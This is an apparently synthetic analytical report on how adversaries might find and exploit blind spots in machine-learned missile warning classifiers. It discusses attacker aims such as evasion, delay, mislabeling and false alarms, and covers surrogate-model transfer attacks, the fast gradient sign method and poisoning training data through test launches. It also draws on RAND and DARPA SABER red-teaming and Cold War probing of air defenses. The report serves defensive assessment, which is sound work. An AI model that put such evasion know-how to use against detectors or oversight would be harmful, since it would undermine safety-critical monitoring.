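# Whether adversaries could find and exploit the blind spots of secret missile warning models

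## How missile warning works and where a trained detector goes wrong

Missile warning means detecting missile launches and alerting the people who must respond. The United States uses infrared satellites, which pick up the heat of rocket exhaust, and large ground radars, which track a missile once it has climbed above their horizon. Crews at command centers assess the sensor data and pass warnings to military commanders, allied governments and, if the attack looks nuclear, the president.

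An intercontinental missile can reach its target in under 30 minutes. *Prove It Before You Use It* (Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues, 2023) reports that American planners set aside at least five of those minutes for the launch sequence of a counterstrike, which leaves at most 25 for everything else, from the first detection to the president's decision. A false alarm could start a nuclear war, and if warning crews miss a real attack, the country could lose much of the force it meant to retaliate with.

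Computers already do part of the sorting, and militaries are now adding machine learning to it. In this report, a warning model is a trained classifier that decides whether sensor data show a missile launch or attack. Developers train it on examples instead of writing its rules by hand. No nuclear missile attack has happened, so the examples have to come from simulations and peacetime launches. How exposed a warning system is therefore depends partly on whether an adversary who never sees the model could still work out what those examples left out and exploit the gap.

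### One launch through the warning chain

The fullest public account of American missile warning procedure is SI 534-16, a 111-page instruction that US Strategic Command, the headquarters responsible for nuclear forces, issued in September 2011. The command released a redacted copy in November 2018 to the Nautilus Institute, a research group that had filed a freedom of information request. In *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, the institute's director, Hayes (2026), cautions that newer rules may have replaced the instruction and that much of the computing behind it has probably changed. The basic architecture seems to have lasted. A December 2022 directive from Space Operations Command (2022), the Space Force body then in charge of the warning units, still places them in the same network, Integrated Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment (ITW/AA).

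An intercontinental missile's engines burn for the first few minutes of flight, called the boost phase, and leave a plume of hot exhaust. Satellites with short-wave infrared sensors can detect that plume (Fetter and Sankaran, 2024, *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*). The American satellites belong to the older Defense Support Program and its successor, the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS). Some are in geosynchronous orbit, where they keep pace with the Earth's rotation and watch the same region continuously. A ground station at Buckley, Colorado, turns the satellites' data into event reports. If two satellites view the same plume from different angles, which is called stereo coverage, the station can locate the missile in three dimensions and characterize it better.

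When the engines stop, the bright plume disappears and the missile coasts upward into the beams of the warning radars. The instruction lists these radars in Alaska, Massachusetts, California, Greenland and England, along with another radar for characterizing attacks. Space Operations Command describes a similar current system, in which a unit headquartered at Buckley operates and supports three constellations of infrared satellites and two types of ground radar.

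Dual phenomenology means confirming a missile event with two types of sensor that rely on different physics, normally infrared satellites and radar. Infrared sensors measure heat and radars measure reflected radio waves, so a fault or natural phenomenon that misleads one is unlikely to mislead the other in the same way. Strategic Command grades each sensor type by how much of a defined threat area it covers: green for 75 percent or more, yellow for 25 to 74.9 percent, and red for less than 25 percent. A sensor type can therefore be graded green with up to a quarter of the area uncovered.

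On top of the sensors, SI 534-16 sets out three warning roles, with these definitions:

- Detection is the identification of a mission event, such as a missile launch or a nuclear detonation, against background noise (aurora, solar glare, interference) and against the known satellite population.
- Discrimination is the analysis that separates events threatening US interests from events that do not, using characteristics such as location and azimuth, the compass direction of flight.
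- Notification is the transmission of the results to command centers, by voice or from computer to computer, with the who, what, when and where of the event.

A warning model could make different mistakes depending on whether it is used for detection or discrimination. If a detection model dismisses a real plume as solar glare, the event may never reach analysts. If a discrimination model mistakes an attacking missile for a space launch, analysts will see the event with the wrong label. The second mistake is plausible because the system handles so many harmless rockets. In the instruction, "missile event" covers space launches, antiaircraft missiles and objects re-entering from orbit as well as ballistic missiles, and there are separate categories for scheduled domestic launches, including researchers' sounding rockets.

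According to the instruction, the ability to do the job in each role is tied to the rate of anomalous reports. Operators can adjust the balance, but the potential for such reports "can never be eliminated". Requiring several sensors to agree also shifts the balance. In War on the Rocks' *Bolt Out of the Blue* (2018), Frank Nuño and Vaughn Standley describe what insiders in the nuclear detonation program call the "silent sensor syndrome", in which ground software that waits for several sensors to agree reports fewer real events than software that accepts any one of them. If two independent sensors each catch 90 percent of events, software that accepts either one will report 99 percent of events, while software that requires both will report only 81 percent.

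### Two kinds of warning, two tolerances for error

In SI 534-16, strategic warning serves the national leadership. It goes through ITW/AA to the president, the secretary of defense and the Canadian and British authorities, among others, and Strategic Command requires it to be "timely, accurate, continuous, unambiguous". Theater warning serves forces in a region who face shorter-range missiles with very short flight times. Commanders there adopted a policy of "assured" warning, which means they want the fastest possible report and accept that more reports will be false, because troops who take cover for a false alarm lose only a few minutes.

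The release rules for theater units follow the same logic. In peacetime, an operator must take two separate actions to send a missile report, so that nobody sends one by accident. In a crisis or war, the site commander may reduce this to one action, which weakens the safeguard when a false report would do the most harm.

The instruction also names the errors a theater unit can make. A *false report* is a released report of a missile event that did not happen or did not meet the release criteria. A *mission failure* is an event that met the criteria but that the operator did not release, including a missed missile. *Event mistyping* is when the final report puts a real event in the wrong category. In adversarial attack terms, a false report corresponds roughly to a false alarm, while successful evasion (getting a real threat to pass undetected or as harmless) causes a mission failure or something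 close to it.

Crews discover a false alarm within minutes, when radar finds nothing or nothing lands, but they discover a miss only if they learn from another source that a missile flew. Developers who use logged mistakes to improve a warning model will therefore have many false alarms and few misses to work with, although a blind spot useful for evasion would cause misses.

Hayes scorns the insistence on unambiguous information. He argues that real information is normally degraded, and that a system designed to assume otherwise is often misleading "if not delusional". He has a point, since the same document concedes that anomalous reports will never go away. In practice, people have handled the ambiguity. Hayes cites a 1985 thesis by Barbara Marsh at the Naval Postgraduate School, in which she counted the conferences that American warning crews convened over possible events. Routine missile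 conferences more than doubled from the late 1970s to the early 1980s, and conferences to evaluate possible threats rose fourfold. Only six events went on to a threat assessment conference.

The same satellites and control station feed both kinds of warning, and Hayes notes that a data-quality problem in the infrared system could affect both at once. This sharing is awkward for machine learning, because a warning model installed in the common processing would have to satisfy both theater users who prefer a false report to a late one and national leaders for whom a false report could be catastrophic.

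### How a classifier comes to have a blind spot

A classifier is a program that takes measurements and returns a label. For missile warning, the measurements might be a hot spot's brightness over time, speed and altitude, and the labels "missile" and "not a missile". Engineers can write the rules by hand, for instance by matching each signal to a stored profile. To train a classifier, they collect many cases with known labels and run them through the program. Whenever an output is wrong, the training procedure slightly adjusts the program's internal numbers to reduce the error. There may be millions of these numbers, and after enough rounds they define a boundary between measurements labeled "missile" and those labeled "not a missile".

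Most classifiers return a score, such as 0.93 for "missile", and the designers choose a threshold above which the system raises a report. Lowering the threshold catches more real missiles but also produces more false alarms, the same adjustable balance as in SI 534-16.

Overall accuracy is a poor guide to such a model, because real launches are so heavily outnumbered. Space Systems Command, which buys the Space Force's equipment, reports that personnel track more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with some 1,200 false alarms for every real event. At that ratio a program that labeled everything "not a missile" would be right 99.9 percent of the time and would miss every attack. (The figures need some care. Taken together they imply five or six real events a month, whereas Hayes cites between six and 20 missiles in one quiet shift at Buckley. The two sources are presumably counting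 different things.)

A model's training distribution is the range of cases it learned from. A well-built model can perform very well on inputs within that range, but there is no such assurance for inputs outside it. The model still labels those inputs, often with a high score, and ordinary training does not require it to flag them as unfamiliar.

A blind spot is a kind of input that the model reliably gets wrong, usually because the training data contained few similar examples. An adversary who found one could count on the model making the same mistake each time. Sensor noise also makes any classifier err occasionally, but nobody can plan around those errors because they are unpredictable.

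Blind spots can also come from accidental patterns in the data. If all the simulated attacks in a training set took place under clear skies, while many of the harmless launches took place under cloud, a model could learn to treat cloud as a sign that a launch is harmless. It would pass tests drawn from the same data, because they would contain the same pattern, but it would miss an attack under cloud.

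The obvious remedy is better data, but for nuclear warning the data can only get so good. Falcone and colleagues argue that because missile launches are infrequent, developers must fill out the training data with simulations, and a simulated enemy missile is only as accurate as the intelligence about the real one. If the intelligence is wrong, the model inherits the error, and there may be too few real events to expose it. In their example, a model overtrained on known Russian and Chinese missiles might misclassify sensor data from a new North Korean one. They report no test of an actual warning model, but the mechanism is familiar in machine learning, and it would be surprising if missile warning were exempt.

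Their premise that launches are infrequent needs qualifying in 2026. Hayes points out that in recent wars, including those in Ukraine and Iran, combatants may fire hundreds of missiles in a day. Fetter and Sankaran count 330 space launches for SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket alone. Scheduled domestic launches are convenient training examples because the correct label is known in advance. Tests of long-range missiles, including the adversary's own, add some examples closer to the threat. A developer today can therefore draw on a great many real plumes, but the data don't include the case that matters most for strategic warning, a large attack by long-range nuclear missiles from an enemy who is trying not to be recognized.

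That last condition is hard to simulate. Fetter and Sankaran note that adversaries may not use all their countermeasures in peacetime, so the defender can't be confident that its algorithms will work in war. They also doubt there would be time to learn and adapt in the run-up to a nuclear war. They were writing about algorithms that find and track mobile missile launchers and other nuclear forces on the ground, but the same reasoning applies to detecting launches.

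Human operators are supposed to catch the software's mistakes. Agahi's *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (2026) describes the existing American systems as semi-automated, with people still interpreting the information and assessing the threat. She adds that judging whether a launch is a genuine threat takes political and military context that an AI system may lack. Falcone and colleagues are less sure the operators will stay alert. Because a warning model will correctly output "no attack" day after day, its users may come to think it more accurate than it is, a tendency known as automation bias. The effect is stronger the further users are from the raw sensor data. Years of correct "no attack" outputs are also weak evidence of how the model would handle an attack.

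### The public record on machine learning in warning systems

The best evidence that machine learning is in fielded use concerns FORGE (Future Operationally Resilient Ground Evolution), the Space Force's new ground system for processing infrared satellite data. On September 23, 2025, the service accepted a second FORGE delivery for operations with the warning squadron at Buckley. SciTec (2025), the contractor that wrote the processing software, announced that the delivery includes "AI/ML throughout the stack" and makes the system far more sensitive, able to detect "more and stealthier threats sooner". Space Systems Command, in its own release about the delivery, described improved sensor processing, extended tracking and faster threat detection but did not mention AI or machine learning.

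The claim of fielded use therefore rests on the vendor's press release. It is probably true in some sense, since a contractor would be unwise to invent a feature its customer could check. But the phrase could cover anything from a filter that cleans up images to a model that decides what counts as a missile, and the difference matters greatly for judging exposure to an adversary. The software is also changing. SciTec promised four more major deliveries within 24 months, with continuous improvements in between. DefenseScoop (2025) reported in March 2025 that FORGE would serve a new generation of infrared satellites, the first two then due for launch in 2026. In April 2025, Space Systems Command awarded SciTec another $259 million to develop the framework on which the processing runs.

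A second product comes closer to a warning model in the strict sense. Northrop Grumman developed software called False Track Reduction Using Machine Learning, which sorts real missile tracks from spurious ones. According to Agahi, it uses information such as an object's speed, shape and altitude. C4ISRNET reported that the company trains it on real-world data and intends it to assist a human analyst. John Stengel, the Northrop director in charge, said it is needed because more sensitive sensors produce more false tracks. Reim wrote in *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%* that operational use was to begin in 2025, but it is unclear whether it did. The claimed 80 percent cut, applied to 1,200 false alarms per real event, would leave about 240. Stengel said the aim was that no real missile should be improperly sorted, but the 80 percent figure does not measure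 how many real tracks the software discards.

Other systems are still being planned or developed. A Space Force team won an internal innovation contest with a proposal to use machine learning to deal with the large number of false alarms, and Space Systems Command described the project as in software development. In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military, asked industry for a "Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine". Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026) reports that the software must combine video, satellite imagery, radar and classified intelligence reports, show its results within five seconds and preferably two, and issue alerts with confidence scores. Those alerts may go to an analyst who must act on them, to a person who only supervises, or into an automated workflow.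 The solicitation also acknowledges that existing tools struggle to "keep threat models current", and an out-of-date threat model can create a blind spot.

Strategic Command has spoken about AI only in general terms. Its commander, Admiral Richard Correll, told a House subcommittee in March 2026 that AI was among the technologies changing the character of war, as The Washington Times (2026) reported. At the command's deterrence symposium later that year, he listed integrating AI alongside modernizing nuclear command and control, according to Defense Daily's *STRATCOM*. As reported, neither remark was specifically about missile warning.

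The rest is conjecture. Hayes supposes that various AI applications "no doubt" supplement the American system by now, but cites none. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* argued in June 2026, from contract records and commanders' statements, that AI is entering the systems used to predict a nuclear launch. Even if that is right, predicting a launch is a different task from recognizing one under way.

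For other nuclear states, the firmest public fact is that the United States and China have agreed that AI should never decide on the use of nuclear weapons. Pranay Vaddi, formerly the senior White House official for arms control, discussed this in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*. The program's introduction describes AI as "starting to creep into" command, control and early warning. The US-China understanding doesn't limit software that identifies what sensors have detected, so a state could comply fully and still run a warning model. The American record doesn't show whether Russia or China already does.

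No fielded warning model's design is public. Disclosures about the FORGE software consist of a phrase in a press release, and those about Northrop's consist of three kinds of input and a statement that the training data are real. The type of model, the makeup of the training data, the threshold and the rate of missed launches are undisclosed. An outside assessor and a foreign adversary both start with only this information, though the adversary may have spies and can launch its own missiles.

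## Setting out what an adversary wants and knows

An assessor has to start by writing down who might attack a warning model, for what purpose and with what information, because too little is public about any fielded model to start by measuring its weaknesses, and a model that is safe against one adversary can be vulnerable to another. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, published by the research organization RAND in 2022, divides a threat assessment into four steps: asking whether the adversary wants to interfere with the system, what it could plausibly do to influence the outputs, what that would cost, and what the defender could do about it and at what cost.

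Zhang and colleagues distinguish stealth, which makes a detector miss something real, from deception, which makes it report something that isn't there. They studied only stealth. These two aims don't cover everything an attacker might want from a missile warning system. Leaders have only minutes to decide, and their response depends on how large an attack looks and where it seems to be heading, so a late or misleading warning could serve an attacker almost as well as none.

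### Four aims

An adversary planning a surprise attack would most like to hide it, so that the warning model labels every launch as harmless or as noise. This is the hardest aim to achieve. A single recognized missile can raise the alarm, so the evasion has to work for the whole salvo at the first attempt. The adversary would not need the model's design or training data if it knew of one reliable blind spot, but it would need good reason to believe that the model makes the same mistake in any weather and from any satellite's viewing angle. If the adversary fooled only the infrared model and radars then detected the missiles, it would have delayed the warning but not prevented it.

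Delaying a report is a separate and less demanding aim. The attacker only has to create enough doubt to hold the report up, and a label that keeps changing might do that. Zhang and colleagues describe an accidental example from 2018, when an Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian. In the last 5.6 seconds before the crash, the car's software changed its classification of her at least six times. Each time, it discarded her earlier positions, so it never determined that she was crossing the car's path. To plan a delay, an adversary would need to know more about procedure than about machine learning: which sensor confirms a report, how much evidence crews require and how long they will wait for it.

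The third aim is to make an attack look smaller or look like something else, such as a space launch or a strike on another country. To do this, the adversary must know which labels the system uses and which of them lead to a milder response. Some of that is public, since the redacted copy of SI 534-16 describes categories of missile event. This aim is technically harder than simple evasion because a blind spot would have to reliably produce a specific kind of wrong answer. Researchers have built attacks that steer a model toward a chosen false class, as Wendt notes in *Counter-Adversarial Machine Learning is a Critical Concern*, a position paper from Sandia National Laboratories, which works on American nuclear weapons.

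Causing false alarms takes the least knowledge. The attacker needs only a harmless event that the model reports as a missile, and existing systems already produce plenty of false alarms. Zhang and colleagues say the attacker would aim to overwhelm the people who review detections, perhaps until the defender stops trusting the software. They add that each decoy that crews recognize helps the defender, because it becomes a labeled example for retraining the model. A nuclear state that tries this also risks the victim believing the false alarm and retaliating.

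### The scale of attacker knowledge

An attacker might know a warning model's parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), its architecture (the network's layout, such as how many layers it has and how they connect), its training data, or its outputs for inputs the attacker supplies.

Researchers call an attack white-box if the attacker has an exact copy of the model, including its parameters, and black-box if the attacker cannot see inside the model. Zhang and colleagues think a real adversary will usually fall between the two. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, uses a finer scale in SABER, a program in which hired teams attack military AI to find its weaknesses. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) lists white-box, gray-box, black-box and hidden-box access. DARPA doesn't define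 hidden-box access there, but it was answering a question about "no box", which suggests an attacker who can't even submit an input and read the label. A foreign adversary of a missile warning system starts at about that point, because it can launch a missile but nobody will tell it the model's output.

An attacker with so little access can still build a surrogate detector, a model meant to behave like the hidden one, and use it to find inputs that cause mistakes. If those inputs also fool the hidden model, the attack has transferred. Transfer is possible because two models trained for the same task on similar data tend to have similar boundaries between their classes.

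An adversary could learn of a reliable blind spot without knowing anything about how the model was built, for example by reading a leaked test report. Even an adversary with a full copy of the model would still have to search for one. The defender's records of what the model misses may therefore be more sensitive than the model's parameters.

A threat statement should also cover what the adversary can change. Wendt uses the term subversion for attacks that alter a model while its developers are building it, often by corrupting the training data. Bastian (2025), the manager of the SABER program, marks eight points of attack on a typical military AI system in the slide presentation *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*. At one, the adversary probes the system to extract information about the model or to recreate its training data. At another, it manipulates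 the environment so that the sensors collect misleading training data. Missile warning looks unusually open to this second kind of attack, because the adversary's own test launches are among the examples a developer would most want in the training data, and the adversary could, in principle, choose what some of them look like.

### RAND's experiment on the value of knowledge

Zhang and colleagues tried to measure how much each fact about a model helps an attacker. They trained a small classifier on CIFAR-10, a public set of about 60,000 color images, each 32 pixels square, in ten equally common classes such as cars, dogs and ships. The classifier labeled 73 percent of ordinary test images correctly. They then attacked it with 10,000 altered images that had not been used to train it, and repeated this for five attackers with different knowledge of the model.

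All five attackers used the fast gradient sign method. The attacker calculates whether raising or lowering each pixel's value would increase the model's error, then shifts every pixel by the same small amount in whichever direction increases the error. The altered image is x + ε · sign(∇L), where x is the original image, ε is the size of the shift and ∇L, the gradient, describes how the error L changes with each pixel. Calculating the gradient requires the model's parameters, so the four attackers who lacked them trained surrogate detectors and relied on transfer. None of the five knew the random starting point of the target's training. The researchers assumed that an attacker guessed wrong about any other fact it lacked.

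| What the attacker knew | Accuracy lost (percentage points) | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, including parameters | 65 | 8% |
| Training data and architecture | 63 | 10% |
| Architecture only | 58 | 15% |
| Training data only | 57 | 16% |
| Neither | 55 | 18% |

The attacker who knew neither the data nor the architecture still did 85 percent as much damage as the one who knew everything. That attack left the target classifier with 18 percent accuracy, which is close to useless, since random guessing among ten classes would be right 10 percent of the time. Zhang and colleagues then blurred this attacker's training images to imitate a rival who records data with a different sensor or at another resolution. The blurring weakened the attack by only 2 percentage points, leaving the target's accuracy at 20 percent.

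On these figures, secrecy helps the defender only a little. Hiding everything lowered the attacker's result from 65 points to 55. Knowing the training data alone added 2 points to the ignorant attacker's result, and knowing the architecture alone added 3, but knowing both added 8, more than the two gains combined. These differences are small, and the researchers give a single figure for each case without a margin of error, so the order of the middle rows may not mean much.

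There are good reasons to doubt that the result carries over to missile warning. Zhang and colleagues warn that results may vary from case to case, and they recommend that the Defense Department run similar studies on its production models. They also suggest that their ignorant attacker did so well because CIFAR-10 is very homogeneous, so an attacker who gathers its own images ends up with a model much like the target. A foreign state would have to train on plumes recorded by its own sensors, and the blurring only mildly imitates that difference, though the state would have better data on its own missiles than the defender has. The attacker's guess about architecture was also only slightly wrong. The main text gives the target 64 hidden layers and the surrogate 32, but a note describes a three-layer network, so the numbers may refer to the width of the layers. Either way, the attacker had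 guessed the right family of network.

Delivering the attack is a larger obstacle. In the experiment, the attacker could change every pixel digitally, which in a real warning system would require breaking into the computers that handle the satellite data. Printed patterns worked far less well in the same team's outdoor trials.

The experiment also measured a different weakness from blind spots. The fast gradient sign method makes small, calculated changes to images like those the model was trained on, whereas a blind spot usually involves inputs unlike the training data. Two models trained on similar pictures of cars and dogs may both be vulnerable to such changes, yet have different blind spots if their developers filled the gaps in their data differently. Knowledge of the training data could therefore be worth much more than 2 to 5 points to an attacker looking for a gap. However, the biggest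 gap, the lack of data on a real nuclear attack, is already public knowledge.

Whether 10 points is a small difference also depends on the attacker's aim. Suppose an attacker wants to hide ten missiles and the model's errors on them are independent. The model will miss all ten about 14 percent of the time if it recognizes 18 percent of attacked inputs, and about 43 percent of the time if it recognizes 8 percent. Secrecy would then cut the chance of complete evasion by two-thirds, although a cautious planner would not rely on either chance. But errors on near-identical missiles would probably not be independent, and a true blind spot would make the model miss all ten. One dependable mistake could therefore be more useful to this attacker than a complete copy of the model.

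### Secrecy as a defense

In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published rules for military ciphers. One of them, now a foundation of modern cryptography, was that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Designers who follow this principle assume that secrets will leak, so they rely only on the key, which is short and easy to replace. An assessor who applied the principle to a warning model would assume that an attacker had a full copy and ask whether the model could still withstand an attack.

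The small gap between the informed and ignorant attackers in RAND's experiment supports that approach. So does Alhajjar's argument in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022), an essay for a NATO-affiliated center on air power. He points out that transfer lets an attacker without access to a model approximate a white-box attack. He also thinks it unwise to hope that such attacks will be rare in defense, where adversaries have the time and ability to prepare them.

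But a model has no good equivalent of a key. The closest thing is its parameters, which a developer can replace by retraining, but RAND's second case shows that this might achieve little. The attacker in that case had trained the same architecture on the same data from a different random start, as a developer would when retraining, and its attack still lowered the target's performance by 63 points instead of 65. Kerckhoffs's principle also assumes that someone can build a system that is strong without secrecy. Wendt reported in 2022 that new attacks had quickly overcome most proposed defenses for machine learning. If no available model can withstand a fully informed attacker, withholding information is one of the few protections left.

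Zhang and colleagues advise the Defense Department to protect model parameters and training data first, because each missing fact generally forces an adversary to use more resources. An attacker who has the parameters can start designing attacks at once, but one who lacks them must first train a surrogate model, and one who also lacks the training data must collect and label its own. The advice rests more on the resources an attacker needs than on its success rate, since in the experiment knowing only the architecture helped slightly more than having only the training data. The researchers concede in a note that revealing such details gave the attacker only a minor advantage, which they say defenders should weigh against the cost of secrecy.

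The argument from cost is weaker for missile warning than for battlefield systems, because a state preparing for nuclear war can afford to train surrogates and label data. The model's outputs are harder to obtain. Wendt describes theft attacks that recover typical training examples from a model or test whether a particular case was in its training data, and some require only the ability to submit queries. A commercial image service returns results to anyone who submits a picture, but a warning system reports to its own commanders. Keeping the model's outputs secret may therefore protect it more than hiding its architecture, which a competent rival could roughly guess.

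DARPA designed SABER partly because published experiments can't show how well such attacks would work in the field. *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), the announcement that opened the program to bidders, notes that earlier research often assumed direct access to a model's inputs and parameters. DARPA treats those results as an upper bound that attacks may never reach in practice. Its red team receives general information about the target but no passwords or parameters in advance. DARPA plans to vary how much the red team knows and compare the effects, which would essentially repeat RAND's experiment on working military machines. It will also judge the red team by how much it degrades the human supervisor's decisions, which RAND's experiment didn't measure and which matters if an attacker wants to cause delay.

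Bastian gives a formula for the red team's effectiveness that puts both sides of the secrecy debate on one scale:

R = 1 / (θ₁P + θ₂T + θ₃C)

P is the target's performance under attack divided by its normal performance, T and C are the normalized time and cost of producing the attack, and the three weights θ add up to one. A larger R means a more effective red team. In RAND's experiment, P would be 0.25 for the attacker who knew neither the data nor the architecture (18 divided by 73) and 0.11 for the one who knew everything. With equal weights, stealing the whole model would be worthwhile only if the theft added less than about 0.14 to T and C combined. A state that cared only about success would set the weights on time and cost near zero, so full knowledge would always be worth having.

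SABER's two exercises involve a self-driving ground vehicle and a small drone. Both depend on models that interpret sensor data, as a warning model does, but the red team can get close to them and try again more freely than an adversary could with a missile warning satellite. The program is also at an early stage. *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (Military & Aerospace Electronics, February 2026) reported a $3.9 million contract for BAE Systems to develop attack techniques, with more awards possible. The work is classified Secret and DARPA must approve any publication, so outsiders may never see the results. DARPA's program page, *SABER*, describes the security risks of battlefield AI as "largely unknown".

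For now, an assessor would do well to test a warning model under two assumptions about what the attacker knows. If the attacker is assumed to know the model fully, the test shows how much damage could result if secrecy failed. A second test, which gives the attacker only public information and its own missile data, shows how much the defender is relying on that secrecy. If the model does well only in the second test, its safety depends on secrecy, and the defender may not know if that secrecy has been lost.

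## Learning from Cold War flights against air defenses

A state can learn about a hidden warning system by probing it, which means doing something the system should notice, such as a flight or a test launch, and watching what follows. There is no public case of a state probing a machine-learned warning model. But from the 1940s to the 1960s, the United States repeatedly probed its enemies' air defenses, and the Soviet Union flew bombers toward North America. The United States has since declassified enough to show what its flights revealed and what else it needed to interpret them.

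### How a ferret flight worked

A radar sends out short pulses of radio waves and times the echoes to measure a target's distance. The pulse that reaches an aircraft is far stronger than the echo that returns to the radar, so an aircraft with a good receiver can often detect a radar before the radar can detect it. The Americans called aircraft with such receivers "ferrets". *A Need to Know* (Farquhar, 2004) dates the first American ferret mission to March 6, 1943, when a modified B-24 bomber flew against a Japanese radar on Kiska, in the Aleutian Islands.

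The crew flew along the edge of the expected radar coverage, or into it, while an operator swept a receiver across the frequencies that radars used. Crews could not record a radar that was switched off, so they sometimes had to provoke the enemy into switching it on. On his first mission from China, Lieutenant Robert Perry reached the Kowloon docks, in Japanese-occupied Hong Kong, without picking up any radar. His pilot made two low passes over the docks, and by the time the aircraft leveled off from the second, Perry was picking up strong, clear signals. In the Mediterranean, crews flew at night, 200 to 500 feet above the mountains, to surprise German radar operators.

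When a signal appeared, the operator displayed its pulses on a screen and noted their main features, according to a 1946 Navy manual that Farquhar cites. Good operators could also recognize a type of radar by the hum of its pulses.

| Feature of the signal | What it told the crew |
|---|---|
| Carrier frequency | The type of radar, and the frequency a jammer would have to cover |
| Pulses per second | The radar's maximum useful range, since an echo should return before the next pulse leaves |
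| Pulse length | How finely the radar could separate targets close together |
| Beam width | How exactly it could fix a target's direction |
| Lobe switching (looking rapidly to either side of a target) | Whether it could lock on to a target, and how accurately |

A crew could work out what a radar was for from its signal, without seeing it. The spacing of the pulses gave a clue to the radar's range. At 300 pulses a second, there is just enough time between pulses for an echo to return from 500 kilometers away. Early warning radars used high power, low frequencies, wide beams and long, widely spaced pulses. Radars that guided fighters toward an intruder used higher frequencies, shorter pulses and narrower beams, which made them more accurate over a shorter range.

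A ferret crew located a radar by taking bearings on its signal from several points along the route and plotting where the lines crossed. In August 1946 Yugoslavia shot down an American transport plane, and the American air command in Europe wanted to know whether radar had aimed the guns. Two B-17 ferrets, taking care to stay out of Yugoslav airspace, picked up the distinctive 570-megahertz signal of a Würzburg, a German wartime radar. The bearings crossed at a former German radar school, where the Yugoslavs had evidently restored one.

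After enough flights, analysts could map the radar sites, estimate each one's range and see the gaps between them. Between May 1943 and September 1944, the Mediterranean ferrets flew 184 sorties and found 450 radar sites. Allied staffs used the results to plan landings and bombing raids.

The absence of radar signals was much harder to interpret. According to Farquhar, American ferrets patrolled the Baltic and the edges of the Soviet zones in Germany and Austria about three times a week after the war. They found between six and 12 early warning radars operating at a time, with a range of only about 100 miles. The Soviets moved these radars around to hide how few they had. Apart from the Yugoslav Würzburg, the crews found no radars for aiming antiaircraft guns. They could not tell whether the Soviets had none or were keeping them near more important targets deep inside the country.

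Farquhar argues that the Air Force gave up its doctrine of precisely bombing selected industries because reconnaissance could not supply enough information on Soviet targets. It planned instead to destroy whole cities with atomic bombs, which required less exact intelligence. An adversary that fails to find a weak point in a warning system might likewise settle for a cruder attack that doesn't depend on one.

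### Flights that taught the defender

By 1956 the CIA had an aircraft, the U-2, that it hoped could fly over Soviet air defenses instead of around them. The U-2 cruised above 65,000 feet, where American planners hoped Soviet radars had a blind spot and could not reliably track it. Between June 20 and July 10, 1956, U-2s made eight flights over the Soviet bloc. CIA analysts then studied intercepted Soviet communications to judge how the air defenses had performed.

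The eight flights came as a surprise, but the Soviets detected all of them. The analysts tentatively concluded that Soviet radar coverage extended to the U-2's altitude. On July 10 the defenders tracked one aircraft for at least 3,000 miles with only two short periods of confusion, and one of their altitude reports, 68,800 feet, was only 100 feet off. The U-2's planners had hoped it would go undetected, but it was safe for the time being because Soviet fighters and missiles could not reach it.

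In the July 5 intercepts, the Soviet network appeared to lose the aircraft as it entered Soviet territory, while another track headed back west. When a track reappeared beyond Moscow, only Moscow was reporting it, nobody had labeled it hostile, and the reported height was almost exactly half the true one. The analysts thought the Soviets had probably dropped the track on purpose, to avoid telling the whole network that an intruder was approaching the capital and that nobody could stop it. Four days later, the reported altitudes were consistently above 50,000 feet.

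If that explanation is right, an analyst with only the July 5 intercepts could easily have concluded that Soviet radar coverage failed just inside the border. The radars had probably detected the aircraft throughout, and only the reports were missing or false. An adversary that fires a test missile past a warning system and sees no reaction could make the same mistake.

The flights also improved the defenses they were testing. By July 9, the analysts saw better tracking. The Soviets had also grounded civil aircraft while a U-2 was overhead and moved MiG-19 fighters into East Germany and Poland. The analysts believed the missions had hastened the introduction of a new height-finding radar. They found one possible weakness in the network, which seemed to become confused when many of its own fighters were in the air, but they lacked the data to say how many it could handle.

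In the 1950s the United States and Canada built a chain of warning radars across the Arctic. Soviet long-range bombers and reconnaissance aircraft flew toward it and toward Alaska, usually staying in international airspace. Their crews could note which radars were transmitting, where American or Canadian fighters met them, and how long the fighters took to arrive. In March 1963 two Soviet reconnaissance aircraft crossed part of southwestern Alaska before American fighters could reach them. The flight had again exposed a weakness, which the Air Force began to fix by sending faster F-106 fighters to Alaska.

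The lessons Soviet planners drew from these flights are much less well documented than those the Americans drew from theirs. Russia still flies bombers toward Alaska, so its commanders presumably see some value in the flights, but much of that value may lie in training and political signaling.

### PALLADIUM and the smallest visible target

When the Soviets shot down a U-2 in May 1960, the CIA was already developing its successor, OXCART. The new aircraft was to fly at about 90,000 feet and more than three times the speed of sound, and its designers shaped it to return only a weak radar echo. President Eisenhower let the development continue after the shootdown. But according to Poteat (2014), in *Scientific and Technical Intelligence*, he ruled out flights over the Soviet Union unless the CIA could prove that the aircraft would be invisible to Soviet radar. Eugene Poteat, an engineer the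 CIA had recruited from Cape Canaveral, took on the job of measuring those radars.

Engineers describe how large a target looks to a radar by its radar cross section, σ. For a given radar, the power P of the echo follows this proportion:

P ∝ T G² σ / R⁴

T is the transmitted power, G measures how strongly the antenna concentrates that power toward the target, and R is the distance. The operator sees the target only if P exceeds the faintest echo that the receiver and operator can pick out. Because P falls with the fourth power of R, designers must cut an aircraft's cross section to a sixteenth to halve the range at which a radar detects it.

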